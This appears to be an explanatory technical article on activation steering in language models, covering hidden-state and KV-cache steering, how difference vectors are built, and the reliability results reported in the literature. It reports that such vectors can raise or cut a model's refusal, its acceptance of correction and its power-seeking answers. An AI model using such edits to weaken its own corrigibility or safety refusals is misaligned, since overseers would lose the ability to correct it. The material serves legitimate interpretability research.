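# Activation steering in language models: adding difference vectors to hidden states or to cached keys and values

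## Where a transformer keeps the information that steering changes

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the numbers the model computes while it runs. They leave the model's weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. In most versions, researchers run the model on prompts that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and on matched prompts that do not. They then subtract the average internal state for the second group from the average for the first. The result is usually called a steering vector, or more plainly a difference vector.

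Hidden-state steering adds a vector to the hidden states that the model computes for each token. Cache steering adds vectors to the stored key and value vectors through which earlier tokens influence later ones. Braun notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) that a steering vector usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Whoever runs the model can also change the vector's strength or remove it between requests. Researchers can use steering to study how the model works internally. If adding a vector in one direction changes a behaviour and adding vectors of the same size in other directions does not, the first direction probably plays some part in producing that behaviour.

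### One token through one layer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This section uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, as an example because it has a typical design and appears in steering experiments. The model is a transformer, with modest changes to the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer.

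The model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the sum of its embedding and the output of every layer so far, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it. The hidden state is also commonly called the residual stream.

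Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. When token $i$ enters a layer with hidden state $x_i$, the layer first normalises a copy of $x_i$ by dividing it by the root mean square of its 4,096 numbers and multiplying each number by a learned factor. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each block, but Llama-style models normalise before it, as do the test models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). With this order, the layer rescales only the copy that enters the block, while $x_i$ itself continues unscaled, along with anything an experimenter has added to it. Because normalisation rescales the added vector with the rest of the copy, the same vector changes the block's input less when the hidden state is long than when it is short.

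Three learned matrices turn the normalised copy into a query, a key and a value. The key determines how much later tokens attend to this token, and the value is what they receive from it when they do. The model matches the query against the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much this token attends to them. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key and value. Each head's vectors have 128 numbers, so at each layer the token has 1,024 numbers of key, 1,024 of value and 4,096 of query.

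Within one head, the output for token $i$ is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the size of the head, 128 in this model. The indices $j$ and $m$ both run over token $i$ and all the tokens before it. The attention score $s_{ij}$ is a scaled dot product of query and key. The middle expression is the softmax function, which turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to one. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

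Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from becoming too large. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Without the scaling, scores in a head of 128 dimensions would typically differ by ten or more, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on a single token, leaving almost no gradient for training.

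The dot product alone does not account for word order. Most current models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position; $q_i$ and $k_j$ in the formula are the vectors after rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 64 pairs per head, the fastest pair rotates by one radian per token and the slowest by less than three millionths of a radian. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on the tokens' positions only through the distance between them.

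RoPE encodes position in the keys but not in the values, a difference that matters when editing them. A token passes on the same value whether the token receiving it is one position later or a thousand, so García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, call this pathway position-blind. They also built a variant that rotates values, and they note that DeepSeek-V4 does the same for a different reason. Its compressed cache shares storage between keys and values, so the values also pick up position information, and the model has to undo the rotation in the output.

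To finish the attention block, the layer joins the outputs of the 32 query heads into one vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix and adds the product to $x_i$. The feed-forward block then normalises a copy of the sum, expands it to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function, compresses the result to 4,096 numbers and adds that to the hidden state. It processes each token separately, and information passes from one token to another only through attention. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

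Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the hidden state rather than overwrite it, whatever one layer adds persists until another actively removes it. They saw hints that some components do remove information in this way. Similarly, a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 15 forms part of the input to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

### Prefill, decoding and the cache

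A model produces text in two phases, prefill and decoding. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) describes both in its survey of how serving systems manage memory. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, usually in a single pass, and stores the key and value of every prompt token at every layer in the KV cache. During decoding, the model repeatedly selects one token, runs it through all the layers, attends from it to everything in the cache, and appends its key and value at each layer.

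Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden states, keys and values don't change as the text continues. The model can therefore cache the keys and values instead of recomputing them. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), this reduces the computation for each new token from growing with the square of the text's length to growing in proportion to it. Queries don't need to be cached because the model uses each one only at its own step.

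Li and colleagues calculate the memory the cache takes by multiplying together the number of layers, key-value heads per layer, dimensions per head, tokens and bytes per number, then doubling the result to count both keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B that comes to 65,536 numbers per token, or 128 KiB at two bytes each. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about 131 megabytes, and one of 128K tokens takes 16 GiB. The cache would be four times as large if each of the 32 query heads had its own keys and values, which is a large part of why Meta's engineers let the heads share them.

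Once a prompt token has gone through the last layer, its hidden states are no longer needed, so the software can discard them and keep only the token's keys and values in the cache. Apart from the text itself, later tokens get information from earlier ones only through this cache.

### Two places to add a vector

Hidden-state steering changes the temporary state. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes it as adding one vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer, often for every token the model generates, so that the altered state affects all later components and tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Because the model derives keys and values from hidden states, the addition also changes every key and value the model later computes from the steered state.

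Cache steering changes state that the model keeps while generating later tokens. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) let the model finish prefill, then add difference vectors once to the stored keys and values of a chosen token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changes 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value at each layer, or 65,536 numbers across all 32 layers. The prompt tokens' hidden states have already been computed, so the edit can affect the output only when later tokens attend to the altered entry. Editing the key changes how much attention that entry receives, while editing the value changes what later tokens receive from it without changing the attention weights in that layer.

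Arithmetic on learned vectors is older than either method. Researchers showed in 2013 that sums and differences of word vectors capture some analogies, and later that moving along one direction in an image generator adds a smile to a face. For language models, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find, for each target sentence, a vector that would make the smallest GPT-2 model, with its weights frozen, write exactly that sentence. Vectors added at layer 6 of 12 reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. Adding them only at the first step still scored 99.8, but vectors added at the embedding scored only 34, and vectors added just before the output only 7. Each vector encodes one sentence rather than a general behaviour, but Subramani and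 colleagues also took the difference between the average vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and used it to reverse the sentiment of new sentences. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, obtained steering vectors without a search. They ran the model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other and added the difference during generation. A separate group independently developed a similar method for making answers more truthful. In 2025 Belitsky and colleagues applied the approach to the cache.

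### The assumption that behaviours are directions

Both operations add the same vector whatever the prompt, which makes sense only if a behaviour corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space where the vector is added. In the ideal case Im and Li describe, each hidden state on a prompt with the behaviour equals the hidden state on its matched prompt plus one constant vector. Real models only approximate this. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent meaningful concepts as approximately linear directions. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) says that the empirical work overwhelmingly supports it, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ on when two representations count as the same.

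Much of the evidence for the assumption that models represent information linearly comes from probes, simple linear classifiers that researchers train on hidden states. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), probes recover parts of speech, named entities, and information about space and time, though not every representation is perfectly linear. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses that direction to choose its next word, which steering requires. Braun provides more direct evidence by testing steering itself in Llama 2-7B-Chat, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the differences from individual prompt pairs pointed the same way, and where the states with and without the behaviour were well separated along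 the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. These results suggest that the assumption holds better for some behaviours than for others, so researchers have to check it for each one.

Before RoPE, keys and values are linear functions of the normalised hidden state, so a direction in the hidden state generally has a counterpart in each of them, and vice versa. But the matrices that produce them reduce 4,096 dimensions to 1,024, so each matrix sends at least 3,072 independent directions to zero. A behaviour can therefore be easy to detect in a layer's hidden states but barely detectable in that layer's keys or in its values.

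Even when a model represents a behaviour linearly, an experimenter may not find the right direction. Models store many more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which is known as superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* notes that a direction estimated from a limited set of contrasting prompts may therefore also contain other properties that happened to accompany the behaviour in those prompts.

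## How the difference vector is built

To build a difference vector, researchers record the model's internal state at a chosen layer and token for both prompts of each matched pair. They subtract the state on the negative prompt, the one without the behaviour, from the state on the positive prompt and average the results over all pairs. For $N$ pairs,

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_\ell(p_n^+)-h_\ell(p_n^-)\right],$$

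where $p_n^+$ and $p_n^-$ are the positive and negative prompts of pair $n$, and $h_\ell(p)$ is the state at layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$.

Suppose each state had only three numbers. In the first pair the positive state is (2, 1, 0) and the negative state is (1, 1, 1), so the difference is (1, 0, −1). In the second pair the states are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the difference is (2, −1, 0). The average of the two differences is (1.5, −0.5, −0.5).

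Averaging each side first gives the same vector. The positive states average (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the negative states average (1, 1, 1), and subtracting gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) again. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means when every positive prompt has a negative partner, so shuffling the partners does not change the vector. Pairing is still useful because it ensures that both sides contain the same questions, so the content of those questions largely cancels. It also lets researchers check whether the individual differences are similar.

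Im and Li prove that adding this average to the negative states brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. In the example, the squared distance between the average and each pair's difference is 0.75. Using the first difference instead would match the first pair exactly but miss the second by a squared distance of 3, for a mean of 1.5.

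An alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For the two differences in the example, it gives a multiple of (1, −1, 1), the direction that separates them. Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the mean difference was the most accurate on all seven. On questions about accepting correction, it reached 90%, against 68% for PCA of the differences and 82% for a vector taken from a trained classifier. However, their proof is about distances between states, and a vector that minimises those distances may not be the one that changes the output most.

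### From one vector to a set of keys and values

For hidden-state steering, the formula produces one vector per layer, and researchers typically use the vector from a single layer. For cache steering, Belitsky and colleagues apply the same formula separately to the keys and the values at every layer. This gives each layer one key tensor and one value tensor, which are arrays of numbers with one row per key-value head. In Llama-3.1-8B, each tensor has 8 rows of 128 numbers. Each row is the difference vector for one head and changes only that head's stored key or value.

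The difference vector also depends on which token's state is read. Tokens attend only backwards, so two prompts have identical states until the first token where they differ, and researchers read the state at or after that token. Belitsky and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, often a newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the model has by then processed everything that distinguishes the two prompts. Cached keys also include RoPE's position-dependent rotation, so two keys read at different positions differ partly because of that rotation.

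### Three ways to write the pairs

The simplest design uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" in Turner and colleagues' method, ActAdd. The prompts can also be sentences, such as one about constantly discussing weddings and its negation. ActAdd pads the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one, then subtracts the hidden states position by position, which gives a short sequence of vectors rather than one. A single pair is quick to write, but the result also includes differences between "Love" and "Hate" other than sentiment, because there are no other pairs to average over.

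In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of multiple-choice questions instead of a single pair of prompts. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the negative prompt ends with the other letter, so the two differ by one token. The researchers read the hidden state at that letter. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

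Belitsky and colleagues built their cache steering vectors from pairs of prompts, to try to make small models reason step by step. Both prompts in a pair contain the same examples followed by the same new question, but the positive prompt's examples include reasoning and the negative prompt's give only the answers. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for many of the examples. The added reasoning makes the positive prompt longer, so its last token comes at a later position.

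Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, compared steering vectors built from answer letters with vectors built from a single pair of descriptions. For power-seeking, one description was an instruction to maximise control over decisions and the other an instruction to defer to humans. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the letter vectors shifted the answers of Llama 3 8B as intended, while the description vectors transferred poorly. This test favours the letter vectors because its questions come from the dataset used to build them. On new questions written to resemble real user requests, neither kind had a clear effect. Text quality fell faster with the description vectors as steering strength increased.

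### What else enters the vector

If every prompt that leads to a refusal mentions weapons and every matched prompt mentions cooking, the vector will contain the difference between those topics as well as the refusal. More pairs of the same kind won't remove the topic difference, because averaging removes only differences that vary at random from pair to pair.

Balancing the answer letters across pairs can remove the difference between them from the vector. Panickssery and colleagues found that hidden states at the answer token separated by letter, A or B, for every behaviour. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the model; for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, this happened suddenly at layer 10. If A were always the positive answer, the vector would contain the full difference between the letters. Making A positive in half the pairs and B in the other half largely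 cancels that difference, because it enters equally often with each sign. Other effects of answer format can remain, and researchers can measure them by re-encoding the answers.

In the cache-steering pairs, prompts with reasoning are always longer than those without, so balancing cannot separate reasoning from length. Code pairs can be matched more closely. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) contrasted code that checks for errors with code that does not, keeping the structure and variable names the same.

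Different designs can produce very different vectors for the same behaviour. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven designs on each of 36 behaviours, varying whether the prompt included an answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five demonstrations. The cosine similarity between vectors built for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the vectors have the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Some designs read the hidden state at the answer token and others just before the model answers, and Braun attributes much of the difference between the vectors to the different computations the model performs at those two points.

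The seven designs nevertheless steered about equally well. On average, each made the intended answer more likely, but each also made it less likely on roughly a third of the test questions. Vectors with quite different directions can have similar effects, presumably because they share a component that affects the answer and differ mostly in components that don't.

Vectors for related behaviours can be hard to separate. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 21 workplace values, including integrity, accountability and innovation. Their first design contrasted two responses to each scenario, one that followed all the relevant values and one that broke all of them. The resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94 in each of three models. They all lay close to a general direction from violating to complying,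 so changing their relative weights could do little to favour one value over another.

Mittal and colleagues then varied one value at a time. They generated one response with all the relevant values in the prompt and another with one value left out. They kept the pair only if a judge model found that the first response followed that value, the second did not, and both followed at least half of the others. The average absolute cosine similarity fell to about 0.1 in two models and 0.45 in the third. Noise probably caused some of the fall, since the filter left only 18 to 38 pairs per value on average, depending on the model.

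Less overlap did not produce independent control. When Mittal and colleagues steered toward one value at a time, average compliance with the target value fell in two of the three models. In the third it rose, but by less than half the average absolute change in the other values.

### How many pairs are enough

Averaging more pairs gives diminishing returns. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared vector plus independent random noise three times as long. Averaging $N$ pairs divides the length of the noise by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the cosine similarity between the average and the shared vector is about 0.32 for one pair, 0.73 for 10, 0.96 for 100 and above 0.99 for 1,000.

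Braun measured this convergence in Llama 2-7B-Chat by comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate the convergence because the small samples came from the same 500 pairs. Vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer, and in designs that used instructions without a supplied answer. In those designs, 10 pairs were enough to exceed 0.95 for most behaviours. But every pair in them contains the same instructions, so fast convergence may partly reflect the wording of the instructions, and a stable vector doesn't necessarily represent the intended behaviour.

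Tests of the steered output also show early gains that then flatten. Hao and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at around 80 samples in their summary and around 100 in their detailed results. They also measured how steering at strength 2 affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Samples used to build the vector | Change in MMLU, Llama 3 8B | Change in MMLU, Llama 3 70B |
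|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 2 | −8.9% | −31.6% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

Most of the improvement came within the first five samples. Some of the early damage may be due to the vector's length rather than its direction. In the arithmetic above, a vector from one pair is about three times as long as the shared vector, so the same steering strength produces a much larger change.

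For cached values, Pustovit found that 5 pairs did as well as 30. With either number, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.13 on a nine-point scale of defensive coding, compared with 0.60 without steering. But the test had only 15 tasks, and these averages amount to 17 defensive patterns in total with steering and 9 without, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between 5 pairs and 30.

Belitsky and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000 for Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.7%, so the number of pairs made little difference. The same model scored 53.7% without steering in their main experiment, so the vector added at most two points in these runs. The number of worked examples in each prompt mattered at least as much, with accuracy at 55.8% for one example and 52.4% for three.

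More data can still help with strong steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for a vegan persona from different numbers of examples. Vectors from small sets worked best at low steering strengths, while those from larger sets could be used at higher strengths before the text deteriorated. They suggest that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise. The measured difference between positive and negative states also shrank as the sample grew, as one would expect if noise lengthens vectors from small samples.

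### Predicting success from the pairs

Bas and Novak tested whether the separation between the recorded states of the positive and negative examples predicts how well a vector will work. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from punctuation habits and personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie. Separation did not predict how strongly the steered text expressed the behaviour (correlation −0.045, p = 0.756).

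Braun's finding that well-separated states go with reliable steering rests on a different measure. The discriminability index divides the distance between the two averages along the steering vector by the spread of the individual states:

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative states along the vector, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 4 units apart, $d'$ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 1. When each standard deviation is 8, $d'$ is only 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily.

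The two results may be compatible. Bas and Novak did not adjust for spread, and they describe their measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference between internal states and in another as a difference between scores for the trait. They also correlated this measure with the level of the trait after steering, whereas Braun measured the change that steering caused. Their result is a good reason not to choose vectors by raw separation, but it doesn't rule out better predictors.

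One such predictor is the agreement among individual differences, the other property that Braun linked to reliable steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that this agreement should predict better than separation because separation describes only the part of a state that lies along the steering vector, while the parts at right angles to it can also help or suppress the behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a measure of how linearly accessible a concept is in the model had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the maximum steering effect in five models. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted effects in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model almost as well, so researchers could screen concepts on a small model first.

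*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* also found that simple separation statistics predicted steering success across several model families. But it cautions that these are correlations, because a third factor could produce both the separation and the steering effect, and the model may not use the separation at all.

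## Adding the vector to hidden states

Using a difference vector takes one line of arithmetic. Researchers choose a layer, and whenever the model computes the hidden state $h$ of a chosen token at that layer, the software replaces it:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+c\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the difference vector, written $s$ to distinguish it from the attention values $v$, and $c$ is the steering strength. The model then computes the rest as usual.

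In the three-number example, $s$ is (1.5, −0.5, −0.5). Suppose a token has the state (1, 1, 1), the average of the negative states. A strength of 1 moves it to (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average of the positive states. A strength of 2 moves it to (4, 0, 0), further in that direction than either positive example. A strength of −1 moves it to (−0.5, 1.5, 1.5), away from the behaviour. Subtraction also works in real models. On the questions about accepting correction, adding the vector gave 90% accuracy, and Im and Li reduced this to 16% by subtracting it.

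### What happens after the addition

Suppose the software adds the vector to a token's state as it enters layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. When that token enters a later layer $m$, its state is

$$\tilde h^{(m)}=h^{(m)}+c\,s+\sum_{r=16}^{m-1}\Delta^{(r)},$$

where $h^{(m)}$ is the state it would have had without steering and $\Delta^{(r)}$ is the change in what layer $r$ adds. The term $c\,s$ stays the same all the way up, because layers only add to the state. The sum contains the model's responses to it, which may strengthen the vector, cancel part of it, or turn it into something else, such as a preference for certain words.

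The first of these responses comes from the attention block of layer 16. It normalises a copy of the steered state and multiplies it by the query, key and value matrices. Before RoPE, the new key is

$$\tilde k=\frac{\rho}{\tilde\rho}\,k+\frac{c}{\tilde\rho}\,W_K s',$$

where $k$ is the unsteered key, $\rho$ and $\tilde\rho$ are the root mean squares of the state before and after the addition, $W_K$ is the key matrix, and $s'$ is $s$ multiplied by the layer's learned normalisation factors. The steered key is thus a rescaled copy of the original plus a fixed direction. In the example, a strength of 1 raises the root mean square from 1 to 1.5, so the original key shrinks to two thirds of its size. The same formula holds for queries and values with their own matrices.

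Steering a token's hidden state changes both the information it receives from earlier tokens through attention and the information it passes to later ones. The input to the feed-forward block also changes, and because the block is non-linear, doubling the steering strength may not double the change in its output.

The model caches the altered keys and values at layers 16 to 32, which make up 34,816 of the 65,536 numbers cached for each steered token. The rest come from layers below the addition and are unchanged. Later tokens attend to the altered entries even if they aren't steered themselves. Switching the vector off halfway through a reply therefore doesn't undo the earlier steering, and a brief addition at the end of the prompt can keep influencing the text.

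### Why repeated additions accumulate

Adding the vector at several layers accumulates copies of it in the hidden state. With a strength of 1 at each of layers 16 to 20, the state that enters layer 21 contains $5s$, plus the effects of the earlier copies on the outputs of later layers. Using a separate difference vector for each layer doesn't avoid this. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from nearby layers point in similar directions, so they mostly reinforce one another. The difference recorded at layer 20 also includes the contribution of the difference at layer 16. A strength that suits one layer is therefore likely to be too high when applied at five.

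When the vector is added at every generated token, its effect accumulates through the cache. Each new token receives $c\,s$ directly and also attends to earlier tokens that received it. If steered tokens get a share $A$ of a head's attention and the attention weights don't change, the head's output moves by $A$ times the average change in the steered tokens' value vectors. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over an unsteered prompt of 50 tokens and a steered reply, the share is 0.17 after 10 generated tokens, 0.5 after 50 and 0.8 after 200. The share can't exceed 1, so the effect levels off within a head, but it builds up this way in every layer above the addition.

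Once a model has written a few sentences about weddings, those sentences also make it likely to keep writing about weddings, with or without the vector.

### ActAdd and contrastive activation addition

Turner and colleagues added ActAdd's short sequence of vectors only to the first few tokens of the user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

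Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Adding the wedding vector cut perplexity on wedding-related sentences by 12.5% and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence cut perplexity on the related sentences by a similar amount but raised it by 13% on the others, which suggests that the vector does something different from inserting a word. Random vectors of similar size had little visible effect on the text the model generated.

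The results on larger models were more mixed. In Llama 3 8B, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector made the model continue negative film reviews positively 67% of the time, up from 42%, but the perplexity of the continuations under a separate model rose from 6.1 to 15.2. The same vector reduced measured toxicity only from 0.114 to 0.108. Some vectors that worked in GPT-2-XL, including the one for anger, failed in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Using "Love" alone, without subtracting "Hate", failed in GPT-2-XL.

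Contrastive activation addition (Panickssery et al., 2024) adds one vector at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. Steering in either direction lowered the average for sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the user says), from 0.63 to 0.60 at strength 1 and to 0.56 at strength −1.

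A system prompt asking the model to accept correction raised the same probability to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it further, to 0.93. For refusal, the prompt alone gave a probability of 0.95, and adding the vector lowered it slightly, to 0.92.

Panickssery and colleagues then asked the 7-billion-parameter model open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate its answers for the behaviour on a ten-point scale. Ratings for accepting correction rose from 2.8 to 4.7, while ratings for refusal stayed at 4.6. Most of these questions were held-out multiple-choice questions with the options removed, so they were similar to the material used to make the vectors.

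### Which layer

The best layer usually lies somewhat before the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects at layer 13 of their 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 of their larger one. Hao and colleagues found that layer 15 of 32 worked best in Llama 3 8B and layer 29 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The best layer can also depend on the concept. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues had most success with "Love" at layer 6 and with a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. Im and Li compared four points within a layer and found that the hidden state at the layer's end tended to work best.

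An early layer may not yet represent the behaviour, and a vector added at a late layer has few layers left to influence. Panickssery and colleagues took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It worked better at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Because they used the same vector throughout, the drop can't be due to a poorer estimate of the vector at later layers. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information.

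Vector size may also explain part of this. Hidden states grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length is smaller relative to a late state than to an early one. The sweeps used strengths of 1 and −1 at every layer, and a higher strength might have made later layers look better.

### How strong

Normalisation limits how much increasing the steering strength can help. Suppose two tokens have the states (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1). After normalisation, ignoring the learned factors, the layer receives (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1.55, 0.77), which are easy to tell apart. If the steering vector is added at a strength of 10, the layer instead receives (1.63, −0.41, −0.41) and (1.64, −0.33, −0.44). Both are now close to the direction of the steering vector, and little of the difference between the tokens remains.

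Turner and colleagues used an anger vector that, at a strength of 10, was nearly ten times as long as the hidden states it modified. They estimated that about 90% of each steered state came from the vector. The generated text stayed coherent, probably because they changed the hidden states of only the first tokens of the prompt.

In Llama 3 8B, Hao and colleagues found that strengths between 0 and 2 made the intended answers more common and higher strengths made them less common. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the useful range extended to 6. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports a similar pattern for open-ended text on 100 concepts. As strength increases, the target concept appears in more outputs, peaks, and then declines as more outputs become nonsense.

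The direction of the vector also affects when the output becomes nonsense. For each test prompt, the experimenters split the steering vector into a part along that prompt's own difference vector and a part perpendicular to it. Shrinking the perpendicular part delayed the nonsense, but the concept then needed a higher strength to appear.

Steering strengths from different papers are not directly comparable, because each one multiplies a vector of a different length. A strength of 2 with one vector can change the hidden state more than a strength of 20 with another.

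### Which tokens

The same work compared four choices of tokens. For each, the experimenters looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs began to break down:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are upper limits rather than recommended settings. For the Llama model, the limit was 80 when the vector was added only to the last prompt token, but only 3 when it was added to every token.

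Steering every token of a reply, up to 32 tokens, did no more damage than steering one prompt token, so the number of steered tokens can't be the whole explanation. The large drop in the limit comes from steering the whole prompt, probably because the cache then no longer holds an unaltered version of the question. If only the last prompt token or the reply carries the vector, each new token can still attend to the original keys and values of the earlier prompt. Steering every prompt token alters all of those entries from the chosen layer upward. Steering the reply as well lowers the limit only a little further, from 5 to 3.

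The test generated too few tokens to show much about how the effects of steering accumulate over long replies. Panickssery and colleagues, who steered every generated token, kept to low strengths because higher ones damaged open-ended text. They suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow a larger change for the same loss of quality.

Even with a high limit, the last prompt token isn't a safe choice in every model. In GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues found that steering later prompt tokens had a stronger effect, but steering the last one reliably broke the syntax. The model predicts the first new word directly from that token's state, so it has few layers and no further tokens in which to absorb a large addition there. A judge reading a 32-token reply might overlook one odd word at the start, which could explain some of the disagreement.

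### Prompts that need no push, and prompts of a new kind

A fixed vector moves every state by the same amount, including states that already show the behaviour. In the example, a token at the positive average, (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), ends up at (4, 0, 0). On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, Im and Li found that adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier-based vector, which did worse overall, raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. This vector was also much shorter, so it may have overshot less.

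Similar prompts also don't necessarily need similar strengths. In the experiments on 100 concepts, researchers compared pairs of prompts by the similarity of their difference vectors and by the strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. A strength chosen on one set of prompts is therefore an average that suits some of them poorly.

Steering is even harder on new kinds of prompt. Hao and colleagues saw no clear effect on 540 realistic questions generated by another language model. The questions covered nine behaviours, and half asked for a choice while half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B graded the answers for the behaviour and for coherence. The researchers concluded that steering is reliable only on prompts like those used to make the vector. They did not compare the model's grades with human grades, so it could have missed small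 shifts, but it should have detected a change as large as the one on multiple-choice questions.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that ask for a style. The styles became much weaker when the model was summarising text or writing emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the styles further and made the text less coherent, whichever method the researchers used.

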